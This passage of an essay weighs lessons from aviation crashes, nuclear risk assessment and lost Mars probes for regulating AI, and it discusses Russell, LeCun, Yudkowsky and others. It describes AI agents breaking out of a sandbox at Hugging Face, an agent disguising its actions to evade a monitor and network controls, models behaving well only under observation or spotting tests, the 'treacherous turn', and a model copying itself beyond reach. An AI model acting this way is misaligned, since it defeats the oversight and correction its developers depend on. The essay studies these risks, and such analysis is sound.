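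Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, note that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether the standards for it work. Cautious companies, simple designs and pilots who can take over may explain much of this record. An AI developer could keep the same kind of records as Boeing or Airbus without having any of these advantages. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, write that engineers can apply mathematical verification only to a system designed with it in mind. This makes it hard to add such assurance to an AI system after training.

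### What decades of accidents achieved

A 2024 study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how much safer commercial flying has become worldwide, based on the risk that a passenger who boards a flight will be killed.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
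| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell by a factor of 39 in about half a century. Better engines, navigation and training contributed, and so did investigators who found out why aircraft had crashed.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954, one broke up near the island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers made changes to address every cause they could think of, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up near Naples. The two accidents killed 56 people. British investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, it tore open at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall, where the stress was greatest.

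The makers had done a similar test, and their cabin section had lasted several times as long. But they had first used the same section for a strength test, and the heavy load had made the metal around the corners more resistant to fatigue. The result therefore overstated how long the cabins of the aircraft in service would last.

Investigators need evidence and the freedom to publish what they find. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had worked on the Comet accidents, proposed a cockpit recorder that would survive a crash. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and other bodies decide who was to blame. The American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the airlines.

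They can also learn from a *near miss*, an event that could have caused a disaster but did not. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

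In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system for pilots. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI companies could adopt a similar system without first understanding their models' weights, although they would have to tell competitors about embarrassing incidents. The AI agent break-ins of 2026 gave outside investigators an early chance to try investigating AI incidents.

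### The Boeing 737 MAX

All of these institutions existed when a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a program called MCAS that tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. In the early design, MCAS acted only if the aircraft was also turning or climbing hard enough to produce a high g-force, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, which required dropping the g-force condition, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The program could also act repeatedly.

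Boeing had classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, assuming pilots would notice and correct it within seconds. Because the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, MCAS could rely on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

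The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, but without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause it. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The Lion Air pilots had to deal with all this using a manual that did not describe MCAS.

Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often pilots will make a mistake. The safety argument for MCAS therefore depended on a judgement about how pilots would respond. If a sensor gave a false high reading once in 100,000 hours and pilots failed to recover half the time, there would be a crash every 200,000 hours, a rate 5,000 times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

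MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so verification could not have revealed the problem. What Boeing had not done adequately was validate the requirement.

The FAA was poorly placed to notice. American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and it had delegated much of the work on the MAX. In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The transport department's inspector general later found that key FAA engineers had not known about the changes that made MCAS more powerful.

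The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had a near miss in the same aircraft, with the same faulty sensor. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and reached Jakarta. Their report left out important details, and the airline put the aircraft back into service with the fault still there.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond and allowed the fleet to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. As with the Comet, the second crash happened while aircraft with the fault were still carrying passengers. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once each time the angle became too high, and the FAA let the MAX return in November 2020. At Congress's instruction,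 the FAA now puts more emphasis on manufacturers documenting failure modes and pilots' response times.

AI companies also judge how dangerous their new models are and choose safeguards to match. If they underestimate the danger, the safeguards will be too weak, even if staff carry out every later step correctly.

### The turbojet argument

Yann LeCun concludes from the same history that AI will become safe the way aircraft did. In his interview with TIME, he responds to the fear that the first superintelligent system will escape human control if its makers get it slightly wrong. He compares that scenario to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people in it without testing it, and hoping it doesn't blow up. Nobody would do that, he says, and airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear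 A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes him as saying "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it".

LeCun also proposes a design that would hard-wire objectives into an AI system so that it could not produce an output that violated them. He still treated safety as a matter of competent engineering in 2026, when he blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on badly designed sandboxes.

His choice of date is a little unfortunate, because Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 and could have been asked about its safety. The United States had also required federal certification of aircraft since the 1920s. When jet airliners arrived, regulators had no experience of them, and the detailed rules for jets came only with that experience. But manufacturers already had to convince a regulator that an aircraft was safe before it could carry passengers.

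Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. This would leave time to learn from accidents. They recommend familiar precautions such as fail-safes, monitoring, and giving a system only the access it needs for its task. They doubt that a badly designed AI would suddenly gain control over something important, because an organisation would first want to see it work reliably on less important tasks. They regard deception by an AI system as an engineering problem to be handled during development and use.

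This is sound advice for an AI system that makes mistakes in a hospital or a bank. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well because it is being observed, since good conduct in minor tasks would be poor evidence of how it would behave in major ones. Slow adoption also does not protect against a system that does harm while its developers are still testing it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an environment that was supposed to contain them, and customers could not have prevented that by being cautious.

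Aviation could learn from its failures because no crash could kill more than a tiny fraction of humanity. That is impossible with an *irretrievable failure*, one that allows no correction or second attempt. LeCun responds that developers would never take a single step large enough to cause one. Whether he is right depends on whether AI systems show dangerous behaviour while they are still too weak to do irreversible harm, and whether developers then stop for long enough to find the cause. The first MAX crash gave Boeing and the FAA such a warning, but they let the aircraft keep flying despite a correct estimate that more crashes would follow.

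The turbojet is also a biased example, because LeCun chose it knowing how it had turned out. This is *survivorship bias*, judging a whole group by the members that survived. Somebody in 1930 could also have asked how to make a hydrogen airship safe. That October, the British airship R101 crashed in France on its first overseas flight, killing 48 of the 54 people on board. Measuring how often early fears about a technology prove exaggerated would require a list of technologies, including both airships and jets, made before anyone knew the results. The objection does not show that AI is more like an airship than a turbojet, and it applies equally to people who argue only from disasters. LeCun's remark that people don't build what they know to be unsafe does fit the R101, since Britain gave up building such airships, but only after the crash.

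## How nuclear reactors are held to a limit on risk

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. At first this heat is about 6% of full power, so a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 180 megawatts. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts. Aviation's limit of one in a billion applies to each failure condition separately, but nuclear regulators also want to know how often the plant could lose its cooling from all causes combined.

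### Estimating how often a core would melt

Engineers estimate a reactor's risk using *probabilistic risk assessment*. They first list the *initiating events* that could upset the plant, such as a broken pipe, a fire, an earthquake or a loss of grid power. They then estimate how often each would happen in a year, using records from many plants where possible.

For each initiating event they then draw an *event tree*, which branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Suppose a plant loses grid power three times a century. Two diesel generators should start and run the cooling pumps. If neither starts, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the core for some hours, but someone has to restore power before the batteries that control the pump run down.

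To find the probability at each branch, engineers use fault trees like those for aircraft. If each generator fails to start 1 time in 50, independently of the other, both fail 1 time in 2,500. Contaminated fuel or a flood could also stop both at once, and the engineers might put that at 6 in 10,000. The total is then 1 in 1,000. If the steam-driven pump fails 5% of the time, and engineers restore the power too late in 10% of the other cases, there are two routes to a damaged core:

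0.03 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year

0.03 × 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year

Together they come to about 1 in 230,000 per year. Engineers repeat this analysis for every initiating event and add up the results to get the *core damage frequency*. They then estimate how often the containment building would also fail, and how many people a release would harm.

The calculation helps engineers decide what to improve even if the total is somewhat wrong. In this example, a third generator in the same basement would help as little as a fourth set of hydraulic pipes alongside the other three. Bigger batteries would halve the risk if they cut the chance of repairs coming too late from 10% to 2%.

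### Licences, layers and numerical goals

Regulators don't rely on this calculation alone. They also require *defence in depth*, several layers of protection, so that an error in one does not cause a disaster. The United Nations' International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes five levels. Good design and operation should prevent faults, control systems should correct any that occur, and emergency systems should stop an accident from damaging the core. If those systems fail, further equipment limits the release of radioactive material, and evacuation plans protect people nearby. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about half of a reactor's core melted in 1979, but the containment building held and little radioactive material escaped.

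In the United States, a company must submit a safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to get a licence to run a reactor. For a conventional water-cooled plant, the company must show, for example, that if the largest pipe breaks and another component fails, the emergency cooling will keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (1,204°C).

Under the numerical risk goals the NRC adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of sudden death from other accidents. That risk is about 5 in 10,000 per year, so the plant should add no more than about 1 in 2 million. Because this takes a lot of work to calculate, NRC staff mostly use limits of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release. The IAEA's safety advisers recommended the same core damage limit for existing plants and one ten times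 stricter for new ones. The NRC uses its numbers to guide decisions, but they are not licence conditions, so a plant's licence depends more on the pipe-break kind of demonstration than outsiders often suppose.

The world has about 440 power reactors. If each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, one core would be damaged about every 23 years on average. Even with a limit on each plant, the total risk therefore grows with the number of plants. Anyone who sets a limit for each AI system would also have to account for the number of systems.

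### Early predictions and the record since

The first full assessment of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually called WASH-1400. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The study's summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors with that from meteorites. In 1978 a review panel praised the method but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

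The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. A valve stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had focused on.

Since then a reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in Japan have also suffered severe core damage. That makes five damaged reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 4,000, which is five times the rate predicted in 1975. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so there were only three separate accidents. At the predicted rate, the chance of three or more was about 8%. The prediction was also for American designs, and American plants have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. The predicted chance of at least one was 22%. The estimate was probably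 too low, but the record is too short to tell by how much.

The owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant had prepared it for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but the company asked for more research instead of building a higher wall. The 2011 tsunami was about 14 metres high and flooded nearly all the emergency generators at once.

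### Chernobyl and the knowledge that operators lacked

Chernobyl often comes up in arguments about AI. One reason is that, according to NDTV, an AI chief executive told Russell that a disaster on that scale might be the best case because it would make governments regulate. The accident's causes are also instructive, because physicists had understood the reactor well enough to describe its main weaknesses before it exploded.

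In most power reactors, water cools the fuel and also slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium. If the water boils away, the chain reaction weakens. The Chernobyl type, called RBMK, used graphite to slow the neutrons, and its water mostly cooled the fuel and absorbed some neutrons. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer of them, so the power could rise and produce still more steam. The *void coefficient* measures how much steam bubbles strengthen or weaken the chain reaction, and it is positive when they strengthen it. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, a new RBMK core has a negative coefficient. On the night of the accident, the age of the fuel, the position of the control rods and the power level had made it positive, and large enough to outweigh every other effect that a change in power had on the chain reaction.

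The crew were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam would keep spinning long enough to drive the cooling pumps. After an unplanned drop in power, the reactor was producing about 200 megawatts of heat, far below the 700 the test required. The operators had withdrawn nearly all of its 211 control rods to keep it running.

The rods were also flawed. Each had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with more than a metre of water beneath it. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed that water out, which strengthened the chain reaction at the bottom of the core for the first few seconds. At 1:23 in the morning of 26 April 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. Almost all the rods started down together, the power surged, and the reactor exploded within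 seconds.

Physicists had measured this effect in 1983, when they started up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The design organisation told other plants that it would change the rods but had not done so by 1986, apparently because its staff thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The operators' instructions did not explain the effect. They required a minimum number of rods in the core, but the operators thought this rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread, and the plant's computer took several minutes to calculate the number.

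The IAEA's safety advisers first relied on the Soviet account, which blamed the operators. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), they updated that account with new information and gave far more weight to the reactor's design, though they still criticised how the crew had run the test. Soviet engineers had meanwhile changed the control rods, added absorbers to the remaining RBMK cores and used more enriched fuel, which made the void coefficient much smaller.

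Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers need a theory of what they are building. Chernobyl shows that a theory protects people only if the machine's operators know it and somebody acts on it. AI companies have a similar problem when their tests reveal a weakness in a model and they have to decide what to tell the hospitals and banks that will use it. They also have a harder problem, because no AI developer can yet calculate what a change to a network's weights would do. The Soviet engineers could calculate what a different control rod would do once they accepted that the existing rods were dangerous.

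### Russell's proposal

Russell (2023) proposed a form of licensing in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a US Senate forum in December 2023. Developers would have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release, as with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. He finds "safe" harder to define for AI than for an aircraft, so he would begin by requiring proof that a system will not cross his red lines. His list in this statement included breaking into other computers, revealing classified information and defaming real people. A regulator would shut down any system that crossed a red line and might fine the provider. Every copy of an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that lets the regulator switch it off.

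Russell later added a threshold. *Germansplaining*, a column in The New World, covered a talk he gave in Munich in January 2026 and described his demand that developers show the risk of losing control is below a strictly defined level before they deploy a product. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace that September, Russell told NDTV that slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, and that he wanted a barrier across the road.

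AI companies object that nobody could meet such a requirement. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) replied with a parable in which the aviation industry gives up on machines and breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The FAA refuses to certify the birds because in every test they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. Russell argued that if companies choose a technology about which nobody can make confident statements, that is their problem. He wants them to build AI from parts that they understand, so that engineers can analyse the whole as they analyse a power plant. As a backup, he would add a violation detector that users cannot remove, and an off switch.

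Nuclear regulation offers some support for this. American rules require that, across a reactor's normal operating range, its own physics counteract a sudden rise in power, which rules out the behaviour that destroyed Chernobyl's reactor. The NRC can refuse a whole class of designs, however much a company has invested in them. But power companies had other reactors to buy, whereas Russell admitted in the same talk that his field was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy something better. For now, requiring AI that engineers can analyse in this way would amount to a ban on releasing frontier models.

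### Comparing a meltdown with extinction

Russell often compares the risk that regulators accept from reactors with the risk that AI executives say they are taking. His figures have varied. He gave one set in an interview with Damian Whitworth at the end of 2025 (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*), another in Munich, and a third in New Delhi, reported in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

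| Occasion | Accepted risk from a reactor | Acceptable risk of extinction | Estimates quoted for AI | Russell's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, December 2025 | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, no period given | 10% to 25% | 100,000 to 1 million times |
| Munich, January 2026 | 1 in a million per year | 1 in 100 million, no period given | About 10% | 10 million times |
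| New Delhi, February 2026 | Below 1 in 10 million per year | Not given | 10% to 20% from companies, 60% to 70% from some engineers | 10 to 50 million times |

Some of the gaps do not match the figures beside them. Dividing the first row's 10% by 1 in 100 million gives 10 million, and dividing 25% by 1 in a billion gives 250 million, both far more than the gap Russell stated. In another interview in January 2026, he said the acceptable risk of extinction was presumably zero, in which case no ratio can be calculated.

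The reactor figures are also stricter than regulators' goals for core damage. The NRC's goal is 1 in 10,000 per year, which is a hundred times higher than 1 in a million and a thousand times higher than 1 in 10 million. Regulators use numbers that small for much worse events. For an accident that would kill a hundred people or more, British regulators treat 1 in 100,000 per year as the upper limit for a site and aim for 1 in 10 million.

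A larger problem is that a reactor's limit is a frequency per year, while most of the executives' estimates are probabilities of a single event with no date attached. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes Russell describing them as the chance of extinction "if we succeed in creating AGI". Some do not refer to extinction, such as Amodei's 25%, which Whitworth reports was for catastrophic harm to humanity.

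An estimate with a period attached can at least be converted. Hubinger put the risk of extinction at more than 10% over a decade. If the risk were the same every year, a figure of 10% would mean

1 − (1 − 0.1)^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% per year

This is about a million times Russell's 1 in 100 million, if he meant that figure as a yearly limit. The gap he gave in Munich was ten times as large.

Changing the units doesn't make the estimate more reliable. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Nuclear engineers also use judgement, especially for rare earthquakes and human mistakes, but a reviewer who doubts the 5% for the steam-driven pump can look up its test record, change the number and see how the total changes. Amodei's 25% has no component estimates to check in this way. The ratios in the table therefore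 can't show how dangerous AI is, although the executives' statements, like the Boeing image, show that the burden of proof has not been met.

The choice of threshold also has to be justified. If society's tolerance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the British upper limit for a hundred deaths would become about 1 in 8 trillion per year for eight billion deaths, which is 80,000 times stricter than Russell's 1 in 100 million per year. Russell compares his number to the risk of an asteroid strike, a natural risk that people already live with. That is a reasonable starting point, but no regulator derived the number from the rules for reactors.

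### Whether the method can work for AI

Before engineers can draw a fault tree, they have to define the failure at the top. For a reactor, they can define it by the temperature of the fuel. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that the debate about AI has no such definition. He writes risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed, and points out that the hazard people name is "AI". Russell's phrase "losing control" is narrower but still ambiguous. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted outside human supervision, but OpenAI later contained them. A regulator would have to decide in advance whether such a case counts as losing control.

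The lower branches of a fault tree list parts and the ways they can fail. A valve, for example, can stick open or shut, and engineers have records of how often each happens. A neural network's weights do not fail the way parts do. When a model misbehaves, the computer has usually done every multiplication correctly.

An AI company could still draw an event tree for the equipment around a model. Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox in 1 task out of 10,000, a monitoring program misses 1 attempt in 100, and the network fails to block 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one escape per billion tasks. But the multiplication is valid only if the attempts that the monitor misses are no harder to block than the rest. An agent skilled enough to disguise its actions may also be able to find a gap in the network, and the same skill would then defeat both layers, as the flood stops both generators.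 The company would also have to measure the rates again for every new model. Defence in depth is easier to borrow than the calculation, because extra layers can help even when nobody knows exactly how much.

Researchers who study nuclear comparisons are generally more hopeful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Most of those that discuss an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA stress the limits of the idea. Inspectors can track uranium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Several works therefore propose controlling the advanced chips that AI needs, as governments control nuclear material. Works on domestic safety rules are more optimistic. Some recommend "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that certain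 risks stay below limits fixed beforehand. They also recommend a regulator with its own technical experts and a system for reporting accidents and near misses.

Hatz mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ. People can use it to borrow concepts, avoid policies that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and some of the researchers take this as a warning against AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. AI doesn't have to resemble a reactor for any of these uses, but it does for a core damage limit to apply, because someone must be able to calculate whether an AI system meets the limit. Hatz selected works that draw lessons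 from the nuclear field, so her sample was unlikely to include scholars who think it has none to offer.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited nuclear plants, objects to how AI companies use the language of her profession. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West, accuses the companies of "safety revisionism", or replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones that permit more risk. The paper traces the risk limits for safety-critical systems back to the first nuclear analyses and argues that AI used in defence should meet similar limits. It also argues that talk of an arms race and of speculative existential dangers has helped companies settle for weaker standards.

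For a nuclear plant, a "threshold" is a frequency of harm that the operator has to stay below. In AI companies' safety frameworks, it is usually a level of ability, such as being able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. A company whose model reaches that level adds safeguards and may carry on. The company also writes the framework and can change it, whereas a nuclear operator cannot relax its own licence. Prothom Alo reports that in 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate the industry.

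Companies can use safety cases, which nuclear operators also write, just as loosely if nobody outside the company has the power to reject them. Khlaaf and West want the public to decide through democratic institutions how much risk to accept. Russell's main concern is extinction, a risk they consider speculative, but he also doesn't want companies to make that decision.

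## Space probes and the argument that AI must work on the first try

After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers could still change the control rods in other reactors of the same type, but engineers can't physically modify a space probe after launch. They can only send it radio commands, and a fault that blocks those commands usually ends the mission. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the first AI system powerful enough to kill everyone will put humanity in a similar position, and his examples include two lost Mars probes. NASA's records contain details that he omits or gets wrong, some of which affect his argument.

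### How an update cut off Viking 1

The Viking 1 lander touched down on Mars in July 1976 and was expected to work for 90 days. It was still sending pictures and weather readings in October 1982, and engineers hoped to keep it going until 1994. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) describes how they lost contact with it.

One of the lander's two radio receivers had already failed. The other was permanently connected to a dish antenna that had to point at Earth, so every command now had to arrive through the dish. A program in the lander's memory kept the dish pointing the right way.

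The batteries were also wearing out. In August 1982 a group of experts recommended discharging them to a set voltage instead of for a set time, among other changes to their care. A station in Australia sent the new instructions on 19 November (NASA's mission page dates the faulty command to 11 November), and the lander never responded.

The team first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. About a week later they discovered that they had written the new battery settings over the pointing instructions in the lander's memory. The lander was using battery settings as angles and turning its dish to the wrong part of the sky.

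Engineers used an old simulation of the lander to work out where the dish would point, and sent commands at high power, hoping it would pick some up from the side. They had to enter these commands by hand, and in early December they left a required string of bits out of three transmissions, which made all three useless. By February they had new software that sent 30 commands every 20 minutes, but they still heard nothing. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, said in a statement, *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), that engineers had decided they probably could not restore contact.

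They had even prepared for losing the second receiver. In January 1982 they gave the lander a program that would start transmitting by itself after about eight weeks without a command. But this back-up used the same dish and pointing instructions as the normal link, so one mistake disabled both.

Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that software updates do not make a probe accessible, because a mistake can break the means of sending them. He compares this to an aircraft's wings, which hold the aircraft up but do not remove its weight. He writes that the probe's dish pointed at an orbiter when it pointed at Earth, but this error does not affect his argument. AI developers likewise expect to retrain or switch off a misbehaving model, but they can do so only while they control the computers it runs on.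 If a model had copied itself to somebody else's computers, retraining the original would not change the copy.

Viking 1 is weaker evidence that first attempts fail. The engineers had been sending the lander commands for six years, and they could have found the mistake on Earth by checking which memory was in use. Viking 1 was also the first American spacecraft to land on Mars. It succeeded at the first attempt and worked for about 25 times as long as planned.

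### What probably destroyed Mars Observer

Mars Observer carried a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite when they touch. Before it could fire its main engines, it had to open valves to let high-pressure helium into both tanks and force the liquids out. The American Institute of Physics's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* reports that engineers originally planned to do this five days after launch. They later put it off until the probe was close to Mars because, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), they had decided it would not need any major manoeuvre on the way.

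On 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, the probe switched off its transmitter to protect it from the jolt of the opening valves. It should have been silent for 14 minutes, but nobody heard from it again.

In NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993), an independent board considered 59 possible causes. It had no data from the moment of failure, so it worked by elimination. The board thought oxidiser had most likely seeped through two check valves, which are meant to let fluid pass in only one direction, and condensed in the cold pipes beyond them. The helium would then have pushed this oxidiser into the fuel line, where the two liquids would have burned and burst the pipe. Escaping gas would have set the probe spinning, leaving it unable to communicate with Earth or keep its batteries charged.

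JPL's tests of the same kind of valve after the loss suggested that one or two grams could seep through in 11 months even if neither valve was faulty. The board calculated that less than a tenth of a gram could release enough heat to melt a centimetre of the titanium pipe. When an Air Force laboratory mixed the two liquids in similar pipes, most trials produced no surge in pressure, but one produced a surge of about 300 times atmospheric pressure. The board could not rule out a failed pressure regulator, a part shot out of an explosive valve, or a short circuit. *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*, which reports JPL's own review, adds that the computers or both transmitters might have failed.

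Yudkowsky uses this case to show how hard it is to do something new, even with great expertise. NASA knew the exact laws of physics and had test chambers, experience from earlier probes and years of careful planning, but it still lost the probe. He says the probe exploded when its engine restarted, but NASA lost contact while the probe was pressurising its tanks, almost three days before the engine was due to fire.

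The board's explanation partly supports Yudkowsky. The valves had flown only on satellites in Earth orbit, where the pipes stay warm, ground crews flush them regularly, and a slow leak does little harm. Engineers trusted that record on a longer and colder journey, much as bridge designers have trusted a proven type while making it longer and lighter. But JPL reproduced the leak on the ground, in tests that lasted days rather than months, so engineers could have discovered the danger before launch. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the investigators knew they were looking for a fatal fault in one short sequence of events, whereas the designers would have had to pick this test out of thousands.

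Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun both chose their examples knowing how they had turned out, so neither the failed probes nor the successful turbojet shows how often first attempts fail. Yudkowsky accepts that careful engineers launch successful probes more often than not.

### The argument in numbered steps

The argument that Yudkowsky builds on such cases has three premises, of which the third follows from the other two:

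1. At some point an AI system, or a group of them, will be able to do irretrievable harm to humanity if it tries.
2. Every test that people are certain to survive involves a system that cannot do such harm, or takes place in conditions that differ from those in which it could.
3. Whatever makes AI systems safe in tests must therefore also work in the first system that can do such harm, although nobody has been able to test it there.

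People call that moment the *first critical try*. A developer might reach it without noticing, for example by connecting a capable model to more computers, so it need not be a single launch or a deliberate decision.

Running more tests does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a developer runs *n* tests without a failure, but a share *d* of the situations in real use is unlike any of the tests. By the 3/*n* rule, the chance of failure in real use is then at most about

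(1 − *d*) × 3/*n* + *d* × *q*

where *q* is the chance of failure in the untested situations. With a million tests and *d* at 1%, this comes to about 3 in a million plus a hundredth of *q*. If *q* could be as high as one half, the total could be about 1 in 200, and another billion tests of the same kind would hardly lower it. At the first critical try, every situation that matters is untested, so *d* is 1 and only *q* remains. To estimate *q*, the developer needs a reason to think that the tested and untested situations are alike in the ways that matter.

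None of this makes *q* large. To conclude that disaster is likely, Yudkowsky needs a fourth premise, that too little of what developers learn from weaker systems will still hold for the dangerous one. Most of the disagreement among AI safety researchers is about this premise.

### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general point in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. People usually deal with danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for a disaster that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so people have to act before the first one. The paper's many examples included a badly programmed superintelligence.

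In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added a reason why tests of AI might mislead. An AI system with harmful aims would do best to cooperate while it was weak enough for its developers to switch off, and to act on those aims only once nobody could stop it. He called this a *treacherous turn*. If he is right, the second premise is more troubling, because the system itself would have a reason to make its tests unrepresentative.

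Yudkowsky argued near the top of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022) that AI must work on the first critical try. He wrote that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He thought that if people could go back four years after every such mistake and try again, they would find out within a century which ideas worked. Another difficulty on the list is that training done in safe conditions has to keep working in dangerous ones.

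In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a hypothetical man called Bob. Somebody considering making Bob dictator of a country could first make him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople would be watching and could still throw him out, so his good behaviour would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

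One reply is that developers could trick an AI system into believing that it had a chance to take over, and see what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this tests only a system weak enough to be fooled. A developer with a good theory of how the system thinks could predict how the result would change for a stronger one, but that prediction would depend on a theory that nobody has tested on a stronger system either. Evidence that current models sometimes recognise tests strengthens their objection.

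They also imagine that aliens offer Earth great wealth for delivering a parcel to a distant star at close to the speed of light, and will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have made a great many successful predictions with them, but the laws break down at such speeds. One of the few warnings would be that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about one degree in 8,400 years. A regulator would have to refuse the delivery because of that discrepancy.

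The story is a fair warning about small anomalies. But Newton's laws were accurate enough to take astronauts to the Moon, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit did not matter for that trip. An unexplained result is dangerous only if the next step is large enough for its cause to matter, and nobody yet knows how large a step that would be for AI.

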